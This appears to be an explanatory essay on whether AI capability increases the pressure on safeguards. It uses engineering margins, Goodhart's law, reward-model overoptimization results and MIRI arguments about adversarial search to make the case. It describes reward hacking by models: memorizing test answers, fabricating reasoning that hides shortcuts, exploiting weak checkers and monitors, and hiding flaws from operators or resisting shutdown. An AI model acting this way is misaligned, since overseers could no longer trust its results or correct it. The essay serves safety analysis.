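# Does an AI system's own capability increase the load on its safeguards?

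## What are a load and a margin, and what corresponds to them in AI?

People who work on AI alignment try to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. They often compare this task with building bridges and aircraft, where engineers have settled ways of deciding how strong a thing must be. The comparison relies on four terms from structural engineering: load, capacity, margin and safety factor. Some of this vocabulary already appears in AI regulation. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must quantify a "safety margin" before they release a model, according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

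### Load, capacity and margin in a beam

A load is whatever pushes a structure towards failure, such as traffic on a bridge or wind on a tower. Capacity is the largest load that the structure withstands before it fails. Take a beam that holds up to 150 tonnes and will carry at most 100 tonnes in use. Its margin is the difference, 50 tonnes. Its safety factor is capacity divided by expected load, 150/100, or 1.5. (Engineers also use "margin of safety" for the factor minus one, here 0.5, but the plain difference is easier to follow.)

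The US rules for large aeroplanes in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) define the limit load as the maximum load expected in service, and the ultimate load as the limit load times a safety factor, normally 1.5. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the Code, has the same factor for small aeroplanes. Other industries use different factors, depending on how well they know the load and how bad a failure would be. The structural members of a building commonly have a factor of about 2, pressure vessels have 3.5 to 4, and a part whose failure could kill someone may have 10.

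Each of these factors multiplies a largest expected load, so someone has to be able to estimate that load. Aircraft rules require manufacturers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the method of calculation is reliable. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an alignment researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, describes what bridge designers know in advance: the bridge must not fall, or sway beyond a set amplitude, under a given traffic load and given wind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) The spare capacity then covers poor steel, a bad weld or an unusually strong gust, while the expected load stays roughly the same.

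Now suppose the load grows because the owner keeps replacing the machine on the beam with a new version 10% heavier than the last.

| Machine | Load (tonnes) | Margin (tonnes) | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50 | 1.50 |
| After one new version | 110 | 40 | 1.36 |
| After two | 121 | 29 | 1.24 |
| After three | 133 | 17 | 1.13 |
| After four | 146 | 4 | 1.02 |
| After five | 161 | −11 | 0.93 |

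The beam fails under the fifth new version although it has not weakened, so an inspector who looked only at the steel would have passed it every time. A stronger beam would still fail, but later. With double the capacity, 300 tonnes, the factor would start at 3, and the beam would hold eleven new versions instead of four and break under the twelfth. To keep the factor at 1.5, the owner would have to strengthen the beam by 10% with every new version.

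In this example, the load is the machine's weight, and a stronger beam does not make the machine heavier. It is much less clear whether load and strength are separate in AI systems, because of how developers make them.

### Training against a score

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build them in stages. The first major stage is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or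 months and covers billions or trillions of examples. The resulting model contains a broad store of information and can continue almost any text, but developers have not yet adapted it to a particular use.

Post-training does the fitting, and an important part of it is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights again. Over many rounds, this strengthens behaviour that earns high scores and suppresses behaviour that earns low ones, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains. The score can come indirectly from people, who compare pairs of answers so that developers can train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. It can also come from a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests.

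Developers want true answers and working code. Both scores tend to be high when the answers are good, but each is only a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, writes $r^*$ for the true aim and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy, and calls the proxy misspecified whenever it ranks outputs in a different order from the true aim. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes two common ways this happens. A checker may look only at the final answer, so that a lucky guess scores as high as a sound derivation. Or a reward model may reward features that merely correlate with quality, such as the length or style of an answer.

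Coding gives the cleanest case. In the set-up of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the tests available in training give each solution a proxy score $R$ between 0 and 1, and a better test suite, which plays no part in training, gives a second score $R^*$. A solution counts as a hack when $R$ is at or above one threshold while $R^*$ is at or below another. Imagine that the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and that the training tests contain ten lists. A program that simply stores the ten sorted lists and prints the matching one gets full marks in training and close to nothing on the better suite. That is reward hacking: scoring well on a task by a route that the designers did not intend and would reject. (The better suite is a proxy too, of course. Nobody has the true aim in the form of a program.)

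Proxies remain after training ends. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that a user's written request is a proxy for what the user has in mind, because it leaves out constraints that seemed too obvious to state and alternatives the user has already rejected. The paper also reports a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, outside trivial cases such as a score that never varies, every proxy can in principle be exploited. The proof establishes that flaws exist but not how hard they are to find, which depends partly on the system's capability.

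### The load on a safeguard

Capability is how well a system finds actions that achieve a goal, across tasks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more loosely, as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. The definition here includes finding because a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal can also find flaws in a test. Capability is not a single quantity. The report calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because a model may do very well on difficult benchmarks and still fail at some basic tasks. A model that is better overall may therefore be no better at finding some kinds of flaws.

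The counterpart of load in AI is optimization that bears on a safeguard. Optimization means searching through possible actions for those that do well by some measure. Some of it happens in training, where the algorithm samples many answers and reinforces the ones that score well. Some happens later, when the finished model works through alternatives before it acts. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Reinforcement against a score and longer reasoning before an answer are both forms of search, so recent progress has come partly from more of the optimization that puts load on a proxy.

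A safeguard is anything meant to keep a system's behaviour acceptable. This includes the filters and locks that the word usually suggests, as well as the goal itself and the way developers train for it, since the load can act on these too.

| Safeguard | What it is | What happens when it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The score or instruction that states what the system should do | Bad answers earn high scores |
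| Training method | The procedure that turns scores and examples into behaviour | The model acquires a habit that fitted the examples and differs from the intended one |
| Test | A check on the system, usually before release | The model passes and then behaves unacceptably in use |
| Monitor | A person or program that watches the system at work | A harmful action looks harmless and goes through |
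| Barrier | A limit on what the system can reach, such as a closed environment with no internet connection | The system reaches something outside the limit |

The capacity of such a safeguard is the amount of search it withstands before a flaw turns up and the safeguard fails. The comparison with the beam is loose here, because the beam's capacity and load are both measured in tonnes, while the strength of a monitor and the pressure a model puts on it have no common unit. Developers can run trials and count failures, but this gives only a failure rate for one model under one set of conditions. A "factor of 1.5" for a test of an AI system is a figure of speech until somebody can measure both the capacity and the load.

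The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European code, which covers the most advanced models, seems to reflect an expectation that the load would change with the models' capabilities, as if each new aircraft wing brought stronger gusts with it. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, developers undertake to keep their risk management current through "regular updates in response to improving and emerging model capabilities".

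### Mistaken or misaligned

A system that does the wrong thing may have made a mistake. Language models present false statements as fact (hallucination), lose track of long tasks and write faulty code. These are failures to achieve aims that the designers would endorse, and greater capability should generally reduce them. A misaligned system has aims that conflict with what its designers intend, and greater capability makes it more effective at pursuing those aims.

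Bengio and colleagues give an example of an AI agent that was capable but pursued the wrong goal. Researchers trained it to collect a coin that was always in the same location during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well, but it had learned to reach that location instead of collecting the coin, as its designers had intended it to do.

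The same report also uses "misaligned" more broadly, for any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. It applies the word to an early chatbot that sometimes made threats nobody had intended. That usage is reasonable for a general survey but unsuitable here, because if every habit of exploiting a bad test counted as misalignment, the claim that only misaligned systems put pressure on their safeguards would be true by definition. Under the narrower sense, which requires a conflicting aim, experiments can test that claim.

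Load on a safeguard can come from loophole search or from adversarial pressure. In loophole search, a system looks for high-scoring actions and finds flaws in the safeguard without aiming to defeat it. Adversarial pressure comes from a system that would further its aims by defeating the safeguard.

Two students show the difference. Anna has a statistics exam and very little time, so she looks for the easiest way to pass. She notices that the examiner reuses questions from old papers and learns the old answers by heart. She is not trying to deceive the examiner, and if the questions had been new, the easiest way to pass might well have been to learn some statistics. Ben wants the examiner to believe that he knows statistics when he does not. He works out when the invigilator looks up so that he can hide his notes and behave perfectly whenever he is watched. Both students pass, and in both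 cases the exam has failed to test their knowledge. They differ in how they respond when the exam is fixed. If the examiner writes new questions, Anna's shortcut no longer works, and she will study unless she finds another easy way to pass. Ben still wants to deceive the examiner, so he looks for a new method.

The examiner could not tell from the marks alone which student was which, and making that distinction is harder still with a language model. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes reward hacking in which the model writes plausible but fabricated reasoning that completely hides the shortcut. From the outside, such a model resembles Ben. But training that rewards only the final answer might produce the same text in a model with no aim of deceiving anyone, because the score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is honest.

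The claim is that the load on an AI system's safeguards comes from the system's own optimization and rises with its capability, so a margin that was ample for one version shrinks with the next. A common reply is that this is true only of systems that are already misaligned, which would make Ben a problem but not Anna.

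## What is the argument that the load grows with the system?

The argument comes mostly from people at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, who published much of it between 2017 and 2019. They started from computer security, where designers have a harder task than bridge builders.

A cipher, a method of scrambling messages, has to survive every attack an opponent can find. A bridge also has to carry many different loads, but these mostly come in order of size, so a bridge that carries the heaviest lorry will also carry the lighter ones. Attacks can't be ranked this way. A cipher can withstand a building full of computers trying every key and then be broken by one person who spots a pattern in the output. Years of failed attacks are good evidence that a cipher is secure, but they don't rule out an attack that nobody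 has thought of yet.

### Search without an enemy

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a numerical example to contrast hitting a flaw by accident with searching for one. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte at a time, so there are $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{2400}$. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave, and a billion inputs arrive every second. If the inputs are unrelated to the flaws, the first bad one should take around $10^{2291}$ seconds to turn up, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may nevertheless find one of those inputs, even though the program's flaws are exactly the same.

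One of the two characters, a philanthropist, concludes that the problem is an adversary who may be cleverer than the programmer. The other, a security professional, calls this almost right but says the optimization matters more than the adversary. Any systematic force that selects for unusual states will find flaws that chance would miss. This extends the argument from security to AI, because an AI system can select for unusual states without being anyone's enemy.

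In his Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, uses the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* as an example. Mickey Mouse wants the broom to fill a cauldron. Soares treats the broom as a program that looks through possible actions and picks one with a high expected score, which depends on whether the cauldron is full. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise the probability slightly, since there could be a leak. The score leaves out the state of the floor, so the broom keeps fetching water and floods the room without ever rebelling against Mickey.

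Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern. If a score depends on only some of the variables that a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the score doesn't penalize this.

Soares also describes a real case in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ignored the chip's capacitor and turned the motherboard's circuit tracks into a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test device and played it back. Soares points out that even this weak program, searching a small space, found a solution its programmers had not pictured. The case is good evidence that search can find loopholes without any hostile aim. It is weaker evidence that more capable systems find more of them, since nobody ran a stronger algorithm on the same task to compare.

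Search also weakens redundancy, which engineers rely on heavily. Soares describes a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software independently and the spacecraft follows the majority. If each version had a 1% chance of going wrong in a given situation, and the errors were independent, two or more would go wrong together about 3 times in 10,000. The chances multiply this way only if the failures are independent, and an attacker looks for one route that gets past every safeguard. In the MIRI dialogue, the philanthropist tries a similar kind of redundancy when she encrypts the password file and hides the key elsewhere. The professional asks why she doesn't encrypt that key too, and carry on until there are seven. An attacker who can read the disk directly may get all seven at once, so the later keys add very little.

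### Why a small flaw can matter more under stronger search

Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, calls a design robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the system being too weak to break it (*Robustness to Scale*, 2018). A design needs this property if its system is going to become more capable. One way to check for it is to imagine that the system really did maximize whatever it is optimizing, and ask what would happen. In one of his examples, designers give a system an incentive to do one thing and add restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect they want. This works until a more capable version finds a way around the restrictions.

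He also considers a system in which only one part improves. Suppose one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Here the load comes from the suggester and the capacity comes from the checker. A commenter on the post, adamShimi, doubts that such gaps are common, since developers who train both parts the same way have no particular reason to expect one to become stronger than the other.

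Garrabrant gives the statistical side of the argument in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). A number drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) If you draw many numbers and keep the largest, the chance that it exceeds 4 is about 3% with 1,000 draws, 27% with 10,000, and 96% with 100,000. Each draw is still just as unlikely to exceed 4, but with enough draws, the largest probably will.

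His second example concerns errors in the target. Suppose you draw ten numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. It will usually lie near one end or the other, with a 51% chance of being near 1. If you keep the number furthest from 0.501 instead, that chance is 49%, so the change of target hardly matters. With 1,000 numbers, the two chances are roughly 93% and 7%. With 10,000, the first target practically always gives a number near 1 and the second a number near 0, so under this stronger search the 0.002 difference in the target decides the result.

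So testing a proxy with a weak system may not reveal how much a small error in the proxy will matter with a strong one. Garrabrant stresses that any optimization has this effect, adversarial or not. His examples assume that extreme options are available and that a stronger search considers more of them. Statistics can't settle whether real AI systems behave like this.

A later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, applies the worry to the inner workings of language models. It predicts, rather than reports, that a detailed view of those workings would reveal all sorts of coincidences and hacks, and nothing close to caring about a target in a way that would turn out well if the model had much greater optimization power.

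### The premises

None of these authors sets out the argument in numbered steps, but it needs roughly the following.

1. A safeguard has flaws, meaning that it lets through some actions its designers would reject.
2. The system, or the training that produces it, searches for actions that score well.
3. A more capable system searches further and reaches actions that a weaker one misses.
4. Some of the flawed actions score better than the acceptable actions within reach.
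5. The safeguard's capacity stays the same while the system improves.
6. Therefore, the margin shrinks as capability rises.

The argument needs premise 1 because a system's capability would not matter if a safeguard had no flaws. Skalse and colleagues proved that, outside trivial cases, every proxy can in principle be exploited, which supports the premise for proxies. For monitors and barriers, the premise is an empirical claim, though a fairly safe one.

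Premise 2 is true of reinforcement learning almost by definition, because the training algorithm samples answers and strengthens those that score well. It is less obvious that the finished model searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a learned model is itself an optimizer, which it calls mesa-optimization. A model could instead be a large collection of habits that training has selected. Those habits might still exploit a flawed score, but the model would not search for new flaws once it was in use. Whether the premise holds is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

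Premise 3 follows fairly directly from the definition of capability. But current models have uneven abilities, so it is an empirical question whether a generally better model also searches further for flaws in a particular safeguard.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In the list-sorting test, a program that stores the ten answers gets full marks, but so does one that sorts. A weak model may find it easier to store the answers, while a strong model can easily write a sorting program and doesn't need the shortcut, so greater capability *reduces* the load. Now suppose that one of the test's ten answers is wrong, so that an honest program can get at most nine out of ten. Only a program that exploits the test can then get full marks, and a model that searches further is more likely to find one. Whether the load rises therefore depends on how often the best-scoring action is a flawed one,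 which has to be measured on real tasks.

Premise 5 depends on what developers do. They may be able to strengthen tests and monitors for each new model, as the beam's owner could strengthen the beam for each new machine. The argument is about safeguards that stay the same.

If the premises hold, they show that a safeguard's margin shrinks as the system becomes more capable, but not how fast. The margin could keep shrinking forever without reaching zero if the later losses become small enough. A developer therefore can't tell from the premises whether a safeguard will last for one more model or for twenty.

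### Inside, growing and responsive

Discussions of the argument often conflate three claims: that the load comes from inside the system, that it grows with capability, and that it responds to the defence. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

The machines on the beam grew heavier but stayed where the owner put them, so that load grew without responding to the beam's strength. A machine on wheels that rolled to the weakest part of the beam would be a load that responds. If the owner reinforced the middle, the machine would move towards one end and the beam would break there, though the machine's weight need not have changed. A load that responds can also come from outside the system, as an attack on a cipher does. Flutter, a vibration that an aircraft's own speed can feed, comes from inside and grows with performance, but it does not shift towards weak rivets.

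If the same search produces both an AI system's useful results and the pressure on its safeguard, developers can't improve the system without increasing the load. Pace (2019) argues in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that the system itself creates the new optimization pressure that designers have to secure it against. He calls this a "difference in kind" from every other field of science and engineering. The argument doesn't need a claim that broad, because the margin would shrink just the same if other technologies had this problem too.

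Pace also gives an example of a load that responds to the safeguard. Prison staff who use prisoners for errands and maintenance begin to watch office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work in block 17 improves, but the prisoners who were planning a tunnel dig it from block 18. Pace argues that a partial view of an AI system's reasoning might likewise make the system more useful without making it more secure, because the reasoning that causes trouble could move to wherever the developers can't look.

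The prisoners, however, are like Ben in the statistics exam because they still want to escape after the guards close one route. A system that searches for loopholes is more like Anna, and may settle on the honest solution once developers close a loophole. If the load moves as well as grows, the safeguard must have no weak places, which is much harder to achieve than the added strength that a growing load alone would require.

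The best-known image in Pace's essay combines all of these claims. It builds on Russell's analogy that "bridges that stay up" is part of bridge building, not a separate field. Pace imagines a badly made bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers until it can bring itself down in one go, and then destroys all the other bridges in the world. Besides putting a growing load on itself, this bridge has a hostile aim, deceives its builders and does enormous harm. A reader may be right to find the deception far-fetched and still have no reason to reject the claim that load rises with capability.

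### How often a system fails and how much harm it does

Soares says aligning advanced AI is difficult for the same reason rockets are harder to build than aeroplanes. Both rely on materials science and aerodynamics, yet a far higher proportion of rockets explode. A rocket goes through a wider range of temperatures and pressures, and faster, which makes failure more likely. It also carries more explosive material for its size, so a small fault is more likely to destroy it.

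He expects both to happen with AI. A system may begin to take into account that its operators' actions affect its objectives, that those actions depend on what the operators believe, and that it can influence those beliefs. A minor error in its objective is then more likely to lead to harmful behaviour. The behaviour can also be worse, because it can include deception, which requires a model of the operators.

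The chance of a failure and the harm it causes should be considered separately, because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and each failure costs £1,000. The expected loss is £1 per use. The next version fails half as often, but people trust it with bigger jobs, so each failure costs £50,000. The expected loss is now £25 per use, even though the system is more reliable. Evidence that newer models fail less often would count against a rising load, but it would not show that they are safer overall.

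The argument about a shrinking margin concerns only the chance of failure. The harm a failure would cause affects how large the margin should be, which is why engineers give higher safety factors to parts whose failure could kill someone. If an AI system's failures become more harmful, its safeguards need more capacity even if the load on them has not changed.

In a note to the talk, Soares distinguishes two sources of harm. A system with false beliefs about the world is bad at carrying out its plans, which tends to limit the damage. A system with a flawed goal and accurate beliefs has no such limit, and nothing in the goal gives it a reason to correct the flaw. Greater capability should therefore help with the first problem and worsen the second. In his comparison with space probes, engineers can repair a probe's software from Earth only while its antenna, receiver and the code that installs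 updates all still work, so even a small fault in one of them could be permanent.

### Preventing an adversary

People who make this argument mostly recommend avoiding building a system that pushes against its safeguards, rather than strengthening the safeguards. Soares calls trying to outsmart arbitrarily intelligent adversaries "a losing game." He thinks nobody should run a program that would try to resist being shut down, even if they are convinced that the attempt would fail.

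The MIRI dialogue gives the same advice in terms of search, saying that developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. A developer who runs one anyway, and relies on barriers to make sure it finds nothing, is assuming that the barriers cover every route. The password file again illustrates a better approach. A good designer stores only a one-way hash of each password instead of hiding the passwords more carefully. The hash is a scrambled version that lets the computer check a password without keeping it, so an attacker who reads the file still can't log in with what is there. The design no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will read the file, which would otherwise have come under a lot of pressure.

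For AI, the dialogue suggests a system that measures its own improvement and suspends itself once it passes a set limit, until a programmer has checked its progress. Then nobody has to guess how fast the system might improve, or be quick enough to stop it. The system should also use only the methods its operators have approved, rather than any method they haven't forbidden. Other defences are still worthwhile as a fallback, as long as they don't make the whole system harder to understand.

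Soares's discussion of an off switch shows how difficult prevention can be. He wants operators to be able to switch a system from its normal goal to being suspended. The system should have no incentive to control the switch, but should have an incentive not to break it by accident. One proposal removes the motive for tampering by adjusting the system's objective so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone uses the switch. But this is equivalent to having the system assume that nobody will ever use the switch, so it would approve a software update that deleted the switch's code as useless. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that met all the conditions at once.

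Garrabrant accepts that full robustness may be out of reach. In that case, he says, developers might end up relying on fairly fragile designs, and would need to stop short of the point where those break. To do that, they would need some idea of where the limit is. An engineer who wants to lengthen a bridge first works out which part would fail if everything were longer. Similarly, developers would need to find out which part of an AI safeguard would fail as the system becomes more capable, and how quickly the system is approaching that point.

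## How does stronger optimization use up a fixed margin?

As a search gets stronger, a fixed safeguard's margin may shrink quickly, slowly or not at all, depending largely on how the safeguard fails. The simplest case is a check that occasionally lets a bad plan through.

### Many tries against one check

Suppose that a program checks an AI system's plans before the system carries them out, and that it wrongly accepts a bad plan with probability $e$. It rejects a single bad plan with probability $1-e$. If its errors are independent, it rejects $n$ bad plans in a row with probability $(1-e)^n$, so the chance that it accepts at least one is

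$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

For an error rate of one in a million, the formula gives these values:

| Bad plans tried | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Here, capacity and load do have a common unit, the number of bad plans. If the developers will tolerate a 1% chance of failure, the check has a capacity of about 10,000 bad plans. Its safety factor is 10 against a system that tries 1,000 of them and 0.1 against a system that tries 100,000, even though the check is the same.

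If a system tries $n$ bad plans and a check wrongly approves each with probability $e$, the risk that at least one gets through is roughly $n$ times $e$, as long as that risk is small. To hold the risk steady, $e$ must fall as fast as $n$ rises, so a system that tries 1,000 times as many bad plans needs a check that errs a thousandth as often. Such low error rates are also hard to confirm. If a check errs on one in a million bad plans, developers who test it on 100,000 have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors, but it would still probably fail against a system that tried a million.

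The same formula describes the benefits of search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance. If each attempt also has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad plan that the check accepts, the risk of at least one such plan in 50 attempts is 0.005%. Increasing the number of attempts to a million raises the chance of success by half a percentage point and the risk by 63 points.

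A system could avoid this by stopping at the first plan the check accepts. If each attempt yields an accepted good plan with probability $p$ and an accepted bad one with probability $b$, the first accepted plan is bad with probability $b/(p+b)$, however long the search takes. With the numbers above, that probability is about 1 in 100,000, but it rises to one half if the problem is so hard that $p$ is also one in a million. A more capable system has a higher $p$ on familiar tasks, so it is safer on those. But people will probably also give it tasks that used to be out of reach, where $p$ may be low.

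### Picking the highest score

Many systems compare candidate plans and choose the one with the highest score, rather than stopping at the first acceptable one. Goodhart's law applies to this kind of selection. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How badly the measure fails depends on its errors.

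In a simple model, a system draws $n$ plans and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Each plan's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and the true value and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Plans compared | Average proxy score of the winner | Its average true value | Chance that the winner is worse than an average plan |
|---|---|---|---|
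| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.0001% |

Error contributes half of the variance in the scores, so on average it also accounts for half of any high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, in which the genuine share of a high score is

$$\frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value}+\text{variance of error}}.$$

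With an error variance of 3, only a quarter of the score would reflect true value. Selection would still help, but the best of 1,000 plans would have a true value of about 1.6 instead of 2.3. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, true value would always rise with the proxy.

Whether the margin shrinks here depends on what the developers need. If they need a plan's true value to be within 1.5 points of its score, the best of 10 plans meets the requirement on average and the best of 1,000 doesn't. If they only need the plan to be better than average, stronger search makes them safer, because the chance of choosing a worse-than-average plan (the last column of the table) is exactly $1/(n+1)$. So an imperfect proxy isn't enough to show that load rises with capability.

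### When rare errors are enormous

Stronger optimization has a different effect if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, with a few days of extreme gains or losses.

Suppose that true value is still normal, but the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 10 plans, the largest error is typically about 4, so true value still somewhat affects which plan wins. Among 10,000 plans, the largest error is typically about 120 and the second largest about 77, while the best true value is below 4. The plan with the largest error therefore wins almost regardless of its true value. Its expected true value is close to 0, as it would be for a plan picked at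 random, so the extra searching gains almost nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind for a system that accepts any plan whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average for all plans, under these conditions:

- the error and the true value are independent;
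- the true value has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed;
- extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. (Formally, for some $p>1$, $t^p$ times the chance that the true value exceeds $t$, divided by the chance that the error does, goes to zero.)

They also prove the opposite for light tails. If the error is independent and its tail falls faster than any exponential, and if true value has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans rises without limit.

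The need for error to be independent of true value is easy to overlook. In one of their examples, true value is normal with variance 1, and the proxy has no error for very good or very bad plans. For plans within one standard deviation of average, the error is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, so the proxy looks reliable. But an excellent plan would have to be ten standard deviations above average to score 10, whereas a plan at the top of the middling range needs an error of only 4.5 standard deviations. Nearly all the highest scores therefore go to middling plans, and true value returns to average as the threshold rises.

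### Penalties for departing from a base model

Developers commonly try to limit such failures by keeping the trained model close to the base model they started from. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

$Q(x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $x$, and $P(x)$ is the trained model's. The KL is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Training maximizes the expected proxy score minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL. The idea is that the proxy should be fairly accurate for answers like those it was fitted on, so a model that stays close to the base model can't do too much damage.

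Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this. In the example above, the base model produces an error above 1,000 once in a million answers. If training raises this to once in 100, the average error rises from 2 to about 22, while the KL is only about 0.08 nats. If training instead raises the rate of errors above a million from once in a trillion answers to once in 100,000, the average error is again about 22, but the KL is only about 0.00015 nats. The other 99,999 answers in every 100,000 are no better than before.

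Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a model could reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model by exploiting rarer and larger scoring errors. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value. If true value is light-tailed, the average true value of such models is no higher than the base model's in the limit as the KL divergence approaches zero.

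Light-tailed scores leave much less room for gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that when true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a KL of $K$ permits an average gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same formula applies to any normally distributed score. With a standard deviation of 1, the limit at 0.08 nats is 0.4 points, compared with 20 points in the heavy-tailed example.

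The theorem shows that bad models exist within a small KL, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL would both grow during training, which might let true value rise as well. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores consistent with light tails. When they searched directly for token sequences that one of these models overrated, the best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the base model's average. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL, and doing so would have raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

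### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had already measured how true value changes as optimization against a learned proxy gets stronger. Having people judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the results of those comparisons. They could then optimize against a proxy and score the resulting answers with the gold model.

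They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as the distance from the original model grew. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

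The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, so part of the fit was a prediction.

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve is $d-0.2d^2$. Its slope, $1-0.4d$, reaches zero at $d=2.5$, and the gain itself returns to zero at $d=5$. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so each of these distances corresponds to a specific number of answers.

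| Answers compared | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes within the first hundred answers. The decline is also very slow. Comparing about 40 times the optimal number of answers loses only 7% of the gain. Reinforcement learning can reach greater distances with less effort. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. If both patterns held that far, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose the entire gain.

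As Gao and colleagues increased the size of the proxy reward model, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

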